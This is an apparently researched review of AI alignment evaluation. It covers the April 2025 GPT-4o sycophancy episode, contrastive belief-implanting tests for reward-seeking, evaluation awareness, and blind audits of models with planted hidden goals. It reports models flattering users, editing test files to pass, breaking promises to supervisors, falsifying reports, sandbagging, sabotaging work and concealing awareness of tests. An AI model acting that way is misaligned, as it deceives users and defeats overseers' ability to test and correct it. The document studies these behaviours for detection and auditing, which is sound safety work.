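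Developers can also use RL to improve such behaviour directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and it scored better on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models. They used only 100 steps of GRPO, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 answers in all. The model improved on subjects left out of training and became harder to corrupt with a bad persona.

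The effect was much weaker in the two other models they tried. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve. Even so, the success with GPT-OSS-20B is a reason to doubt that the Gemini result holds for RL in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

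OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the update. During RL, OpenAI combines weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

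A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer stays ahead when the weight rises from 0% to 20%, but at 40% the flattering answer is ahead and RL would start to favour it.

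OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's rules | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
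| A/B test with a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't identify sycophancy by name either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good quantitative results than to the testers' unease.

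The A/B test was particularly ill-suited to finding this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. A model that learns to flatter people for better ratings should do well on such a test. Wen and colleagues similarly found that RLHF raised human approval but barely changed accuracy.

The episode is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison that removed only the new reward. Both versions of GPT-4o had been through SFT and RL, so an evaluator couldn't have told them apart just by knowing that a model had RL. People noticed the difference within days once millions were using the model, so finding it before release would have depended more on choosing the right test than on having a very sensitive one.

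OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes to its models.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can test Gemini's production models but have no SFT-only version to compare them with. They therefore can't check whether the two versions respond differently to an objection with no supporting argument, or to a document that contradicts the models' beliefs. Both comparisons revealed large differences between checkpoints of open models. Outsiders also can't inspect the SFT data to see which models wrote the answers, or the RL rewards to see how many concerned safety.

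OpenAI has likewise not published how it weighted GPT-4o's reward signals or the scores from its offline evaluations, so outsiders can't check its explanation of the April update. In the work on beneficial traits, outsiders had to build their own training scenarios because OpenAI's are unknown. When the method worked less well on other models, they couldn't tell whether the method or their scenarios were the cause.

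Google could answer some of these questions without releasing any weights. Results for each prompt would show whether the SFT-only and production models fail on the same prompts, and scores from before SFT would help separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Outside researchers would need access to query the SFT-only model to run tests that Google didn't choose.

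## Tests that change what a model believes about its grader

Two models can earn the same score on an honesty test for different reasons. One may be honest because its developers want it to be, and the other because it expects a reward. Ordinary test scores, like those Google DeepMind used to compare versions of Gemini, can't distinguish these models. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method meant to distinguish them. They change what a model believes about its rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes too.

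### The coin at the end of the level

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known video game experiment to explain the problem. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. As long as the coin stays there, an observer can't tell which of the two an agent has learned, but moving the coin would show it.

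During RL, an automated grader scores a chat model's answers, and those scores determine its reward. Developers design the grader to reward what they want. Wherever it does, a model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that no test of that behaviour can tell them apart. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because both models already earn full reward.

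Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model can earn a high reward, or cheat, without being reward-seeking. For example, it may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader.

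An intermediate version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave a clear example of reward-seeking. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, written as though some claim were true. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use it in a procedure they call contrastive SDF:

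1. They choose a matter of programming style with no right answer. For example, a Python program can build a list with a short expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The other two choices are single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles an error or stops.
2. They choose two parties with opposite preferences, usually the grader and one other. The other parties are the model's users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that serves as a control.
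3. They describe a world in which, say, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A language model expands each half of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy writes comprehensions.

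The documents describe only what each party prefers or rewards. If they described AI models writing comprehensions, a copy might write them by imitation, and we would learn nothing about graders from the result.

The researchers added the second party after an early version of the test, which taught each model only one party's preference, failed. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't reveal whom they were trying to please. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. With a second party whose preference conflicts with the first's, a model can't satisfy both.

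Here is how four kinds of model might behave (the numbers are invented):

| | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Gives both equal weight | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ignores both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A positive gap means that the grader has more influence than users. A gap of zero is ambiguous, as the last two rows show.

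Percentages hide changes in a feature that is already very common or very rare, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often a feature, such as comprehensions, appears in the work of the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers that feature and the other party prefers the alternative, and $p_2$ is how often it appears in the other copy's work. A gap of 1 corresponds to a change from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count to avoid infinite values.

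### Broken promises in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

One experiment replaced programming style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the copies made the promise and broke it:

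| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

In the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second. In the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. The late checkpoint's odds were 0.87/0.13, or 6.69, under the first belief and 0.09/0.91, or 0.099, under the second, a difference of 4.21 in natural log odds. The early checkpoint's odds were 0.67 and 0.32, a difference of 0.75 before rounding.

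Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, so random variation in the answers can't explain the late checkpoint's gap. But each percentage also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated a different fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the results varied by 4 to 6 points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap is therefore much less certain than the late checkpoint's 78-point gap.

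Training on the documents also made both early copies break their promises much less often than the early checkpoint had before, whichever belief about the grader they had learned. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made it more salient. We therefore can't use the 9% to estimate how often the late checkpoint would break a promise if its real grader rewarded honesty. The difference between the two copies is more trustworthy, because both trained on documents about honesty.

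The late copy that learned the grader rewards finishing stayed near its original rate, which would make sense if the checkpoint had already assumed this. In a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Fourteen coding tests

The researchers also ran the programming-style version on four checkpoints from the same run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 programming evaluations. Ten of these set the programming inside a conflict, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

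The average gap rose over training for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the others. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest:

| Pair of parties | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
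| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 |

These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for differences between fine-tuning runs. All 14 evaluations used the same fine-tuned copies, so any error from those differences would affect all of them. The trend also varied between evaluations. On short Python problems, the gap grew for all three pairs that included the grader, but on a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

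The control pairs don't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints simply reacted more strongly to everything in the documents. A stronger reaction would widen a grader gap that was already positive, but gaps close to zero would stay close to zero, and the gaps in the control pairs were small throughout.

Later checkpoints did recall the documents more often. Among the longest fifth of answers on the ten added evaluations, the share whose reasoning mentioned the invented preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. The grader gaps still grew when the researchers analysed only answers that recalled a preference correctly, but this check is weak because at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten evaluations met that condition. The gaps also grew when measured in plain percentages and when compared among answers of similar length, so the measurement scale and answer length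 are less likely to explain the trend.

Thinking about the grader more often could itself be part of reward-seeking. But on the four evaluations where the researchers counted mentions of each party, they found almost no mention of the preferences of users, the leadership or the law in the checkpoints' reasoning. So in many cases the model may have followed the grader without considering anyone else's wishes, rather than knowingly choosing the grader over its users.

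### Models trained to cheat

A stronger test of the method used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained without Apollo's involvement. Redwood used RLVR to train the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, with a reward for any solution the software tests accepted. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues then compared these models with the originals on short Python problems. The table gives the gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for comprehensions and loops:

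| | Original model | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, average over three opposing parties | 33 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, grader and users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three opposing parties | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader and users | 0 | 7 |

The rise from 33 to 86 concerns one feature on one evaluation, but the other two features moved in the same direction. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood's impression that the training affected GPT-OSS more strongly. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the model started to follow a grader's taste in programming style. These results are better evidence that RL can cause reward-seeking than the o3 trend is, because each trained model can be compared with its original, though there was only one training run per model.

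The documents may have weakened some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to study. The GPT-OSS model trained to cheat was editing test files only 2% of the time after SDF, the same as the original. It still cheated more than the original in another way, passing an impossible test in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original after the same document training.

### Models trained to please a known party

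To check that the method can identify different aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They told the model whom to please, kept the attempts in which it did so, and had it rewrite its reasoning so that the aim seemed to be its own. They then trained each copy on the results with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Such model organisms can also be used in blind audits, in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone else has planted.

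On short Python problems, every gap favoured the party the model had learned to please. For instance, the model trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between the grader and users. The leadership and grader models also gave the expected results on three other evaluations, but the user model leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

The researchers blame that failure on the model rather than the measure. The original GPT-OSS-120B already favoured the grader on all four evaluations, and the extra training moved it towards users on each one. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a change in the gap is more informative than the gap's sign.

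The document training also weakened the aims it was supposed to reveal. In separate tasks where the parties' wishes conflicted, the three models acted for their intended party 67% to 72% of the time before the training and 37% to 46% afterwards. They still clearly favoured that party, but the training could remove most of a weaker aim before anyone measured it.

Some models also failed to recall one side of the conflict. After training on documents that set European law against the leadership, the leadership model correctly identified which option European law favoured only 27% of the time. A copy trained on the documents about the law alone answered correctly every time. A closer look at the failures showed that the model sometimes recalled both preferences and still answered as the leadership would want, but more often it swapped the two.

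A model may hold a belief only shallowly even if it can recall it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests implanted beliefs in eight ways, including debates and questions about the beliefs' consequences. It finds that SDF did not protect models from the broader misalignment that can follow training on reward hacking.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

Evaluators could avoid all this training by simply telling the model, in the prompt, that the grader prefers one style and users another. Højmark and colleagues tried this with the early and late o3 checkpoints. Both followed the stated grader in nearly every condition, so the cheap method can detect reward-seeking. It couldn't show which checkpoint had more of it:

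| Where the prompt states the preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| System or developer instructions | Larger gaps in the early checkpoint |
| User's message, grader and leadership | 50 points early, 48 late |
| User's message, grader and users | 56 points early, 69 late |

The results of five other tests with stated preferences were no more consistent. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late checkpoint scored higher on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

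The researchers think the main reason is that a prompt describing a conflict between a grader and a developer looks like a test. A model may then respond to what it thinks the tester wants. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, included the possibility that one such prompt was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over two other parties by 19 and 40 points. When one added line hinted at a hidden purpose, it favoured those parties over the grader by 9 and 5 points. The late o3 checkpoint also followed instructions less well in general than the early one, which would shrink its gaps for a reason unrelated to graders.

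The case for preferring SDF to the other method is partly circular. It rests in part on SDF showing the increase over training that the researchers expected, which the other method didn't show. Both methods also recovered aims that the researchers had planted. The results on Redwood's models are the best independent reason to prefer SDF, because the researchers hadn't trained those models themselves.

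### How often models suspect a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an evaluator who relied on its disclosures would have thought that awareness was falling. The institute has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

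*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within a few months.

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

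In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse on agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This fits the idea behind contrastive SDF, that beliefs about what a grader wants can matter more than knowing there is one. But a stated purpose also works as an instruction, so the agents may just have been doing what they thought someone had asked.

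With contrastive SDF, the test prompt contains nothing about the grader, so the model has less reason to suspect that its beliefs about the grader are under test. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model thought the invented preferences might be fake, and found one. The search could detect only doubts that the models put into words. Future models may notice that someone has implanted a belief, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working.

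### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The o3 experiment compares more RL with less RL in one run of one model, not RL with imitation. An equal amount of further SFT from the early checkpoint might also have increased the gap, but nobody has tried it.

The model organisms show that imitation can produce the same result. SFT alone gave the model trained to please the grader an 81-point gap between the grader and users. Redwood's RLVR gave another copy of GPT-OSS-120B an 83-point gap on the same feature and problems. An evaluator couldn't tell from these two numbers alone which model had learned from examples and which from rewards.

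The researchers had chosen the examples in that SFT data to show a model pleasing its grader. Ordinary demonstrations may not have the same effect, though answers written by a reward-seeking model might. A fair comparison would start from the original GPT-OSS-120B and run SFT on solutions written by Redwood's cheating version until the new copy cheated as often as Redwood's did. If the new copy had a much smaller grader gap, that would be good evidence that RL teaches a model something about graders that imitating the same behaviour does not.

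### Whether this is still a behavioural evaluation

Contrastive SDF measures behaviour, since researchers need only count features of the models' outputs. But it requires fine-tuning the model first, so researchers can't run it through a chat window. Outsiders can fine-tune open models such as GPT-OSS-120B, but Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this with o3's intermediate checkpoints.

Fine-tuning also lets the method detect differences that ordinary tests miss, since two models that behave identically in every available test may respond differently once their beliefs about the grader change. But the evaluator then observes two altered copies, and any conclusion about the original depends on the documents having changed little except the intended belief. The researchers did not check this directly by comparing the original and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts.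 A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so on an unfamiliar model, a zero could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

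## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

When a test finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be fine or the test may be too weak. Researchers can check a test by trying it on models whose faults they already know. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to behave in some unusual way, and a second team looks for the behaviour without knowing what it is. The first team can then score the second team's report against the behaviour it planted.

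Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) argued for building such models because there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that trick their own training process. Africa and Mani used model organisms to study consistency training because the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown. Højmark and colleagues used them to check contrastive SDF.

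### Human and automated auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind audit of a model trained to have the hidden goal of doing whatever reward models favour. Three of the four teams found the goal. One useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can label.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, a language model with tools, that can replay it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on using interpretability tools and searching the model's training data, which outside evaluators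 usually cannot do. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on other models.

Behaviour alone can be enough to identify a model with a blatant fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, audited five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work openly. Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

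Petri's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always noted the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores obscured this evidence because all five models also misbehaved in milder ways.

Auditors did much worse when looking for models that deliberately underperform on tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

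### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection: 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others need a particular situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy.

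Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 example conversations, 3,000 of which were meant to demonstrate it. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. A second round of training, with SFT or KTO, then made all the models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating, it named ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

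| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers with activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of answers with preset opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text that the model continued | 58.0% |

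With chat alone, the agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, because to see it the agent had to think of claiming to be one. When the agent had the model write user messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

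Some tools lowered the success rate. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which sent the agent after false leads. Petri's summaries had a similar effect, since agents tested ideas from them instead of exploring independently. A failed audit can therefore result from the auditor's weaknesses as well as a lack of evidence, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

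### Documents and demonstrations

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had SFT in the second round, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had KTO in the second round.

Those two groups differ in both rounds of training. Other figures from Sheshadri and colleagues come closer to isolating how the models learned the behaviour:

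| | Learned from documents | Learned from example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, SFT in the second round | 40% | about 34% |
| Chat and continued text, average over both second rounds | 85% | about 31% |

The 31% follows from the published rates. The four groups of models are equal in size and average 58.0%. The two groups that learned from documents scored 86.6% and 82.6%, so the other two must average 31.4%.

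Results differed by about 6 points depending on the source of the behaviour when the agent could only chat with the model, and by more than 50 points when it could also have the model continue plain text. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to produce similar documents when it continues text, so the agent can read a description of the behaviour without having to provoke it. This kind of audit therefore recovers the training data as much as it detects behaviour.

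Arcadia Alignment's *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026) found the same leakage in smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B. Of 18,584 outputs from the versions trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents, although the prompts had not assigned the model that identity. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt. A developer of AuditBench replied that its main results came from the Llama models, not the Qwen ones.

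Both ways of planting the behaviour used SFT, so this gap comes from the data, not from a difference between imitation and preference learning. The models were trained with different methods, SFT or KTO, only in the second round, which taught them not to confess. The KTO models were harder to audit, but they were also trained on examples of unwanted answers, which the SFT models weren't. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't equalise how often the models showed their behaviours, so some may have been easier to audit because they misbehaved more often.

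A data bug in the project produced a misleading behavioural clue. The bug had put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, so the original KTO models often finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. KTO models produced 2,235 of the 2,240 transcripts with this fault, which made it look like an almost perfect sign of preference learning. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected one fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

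### Equal behaviour, different internal traces

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did control how often their models showed the planted behaviour. They trained two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk in up to seven ways:

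- SFT on example answers, with or without unrelated data
- SFT on documents, with or without unrelated data
- DPO after the model's normal training, with or without unrelated data
- DPO with the quirk worked into the preference data from OLMo 2's normal training

The researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the last method's when the subject came up. In other conversations the quirks almost never appeared. For most versions, an agent that read samples of the models' answers could almost never guess the quirk. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents because the agent could often guess the quirk from the OLMo versions' answers.

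Tools that read internal activations had very different success rates on these closely matched models. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another tool amplifies changes in the activations. With both, the models trained on OLMo 2's altered preference data were the hardest or second hardest to read for essentially every quirk. The ranking of the other training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model.

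Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. Retraining the cake models with the examples in two other orders barely changed the results, though the researchers checked only that quirk, which was hard to read in most versions. Generating the training data differently changed the results even when the quirk and training method stayed the same. Training methods can therefore leave different traces inside models that behave alike, but the traces are too inconsistent to identify the method.

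In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked at how much else changes in a model when researchers plant a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. SFT trained the model to give the biased answer, and DPO trained it to prefer that answer to the original one. Wang et al. compared only models that had clearly learned the bias.

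The DPO models stayed closer to the original than the SFT models did, mainly because they kept more of its medical knowledge. Their medical accuracy was 0.10 to 0.17 higher than the SFT models', on a scale where 1 means no difference from the original. This fits Mou and colleagues' finding that DPO changed a model's weights less than SFT did. The comparison is fairly direct, although DPO again had rejected answers to learn from.

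An agent then audited 163 of these models, starting from ten cases in which the model's answers showed the bias. It recovered racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent could only question a model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

Staying close to the original model was not consistently related to how visible the bias was. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy showed more bias-related words in a readout of their activations (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality showed fewer (−0.40). Wang and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show that staying close to the original caused either result. Still, testing an interpretability tool only on SFT models may lead to a different conclusion about the tool than testing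 it on DPO models.

### Comparing two models directly

An auditor who has the original model as well can look for what changed, instead of guessing which questions to ask. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated passages through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations:

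$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $N$ is the number of passages, and $h(x_i)$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one of the first few tokens. Averaging works because changes that vary from passage to passage mostly cancel out. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes shifts every passage by 0.3 in a direction related to baking, and causes random shifts in other directions with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 passages, the random shifts average out to about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, while the baking shift is still 0.3.

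The researchers translated the average change into words, and also amplified it while the model answered ordinary prompts. A model trained on false baking facts then brought cakes into unrelated answers. They gave this evidence to an agent and compared it with agents that could only question the two models. The table shows how often each agent identified the general aim of the training, and how often it also got most of the details, across 33 model organisms:

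| The agent's evidence | General aim | Most details |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from both models to as many as 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, with no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and as many as 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

Other ways of comparing internal states also work well on planted behaviours. The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found features related to the planted behaviour in all 10 model organisms tested, compared with 6 for an earlier method.

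An auditor can also learn a good deal by systematically comparing models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' answers differ. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences.

Another group of researchers, commenting on *Your model organisms might be fried*, reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench with a tool that also uses a trusted reference model. The tool samples many texts from the suspect model and picks out those to which the suspect assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. The gap between the two probabilities is similar to the quantity $s_\theta$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has raised an answer's probability. The tool needs both models' token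 probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide, but not their activations.

These methods are most useful to developers and to anyone studying open models with published checkpoints, because outsiders usually have neither a reference model nor the activations for a commercial model.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones

The 91% success rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary differences between SFT and preference learning. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss through a constant bias towards cakes, which then also appears on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects, and they found it left little or no trace of this kind.

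Models with planted behaviours can also be damaged in unusual ways. Arcadia Alignment found that most of those it tested expressed less coherent preferences and followed instructions less well than their original models, even when their general knowledge scores held up. One commenter thought "fried" was too strong a word for them, arguing that most were still good assistants whose quirks were just too easy to notice. Either way, an auditor may be detecting side effects that a normally trained model wouldn't have.

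How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms built as a worst case, which need not be realistic, from those meant to behave like a real system. A worst-case model can show that an auditing method fails in difficult conditions. But an auditor's success on an artificial model is weak evidence that the same method would find a fault that arose by accident.

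The sycophancy Olmo 3 acquired from DPO is a good example of an unplanned fault. In a more realistic audit, researchers could give auditors the model's SFT and DPO checkpoints without labels and ask how they differ. The researchers could score the answers against differences they have already measured, and give some auditors only chat access and others the activations as well.

There is some evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) leave different internal traces even when nobody has planted a behaviour. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares an SFT-trained model and an RL-trained model with the base model they share. Most internal features are common to the base and trained models, but the rare features specific to one model follow very different patterns after SFT and after RL. Researchers would have to show that these patterns hold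 across base models, datasets and seeds before using them to identify how an unfamiliar model was trained.
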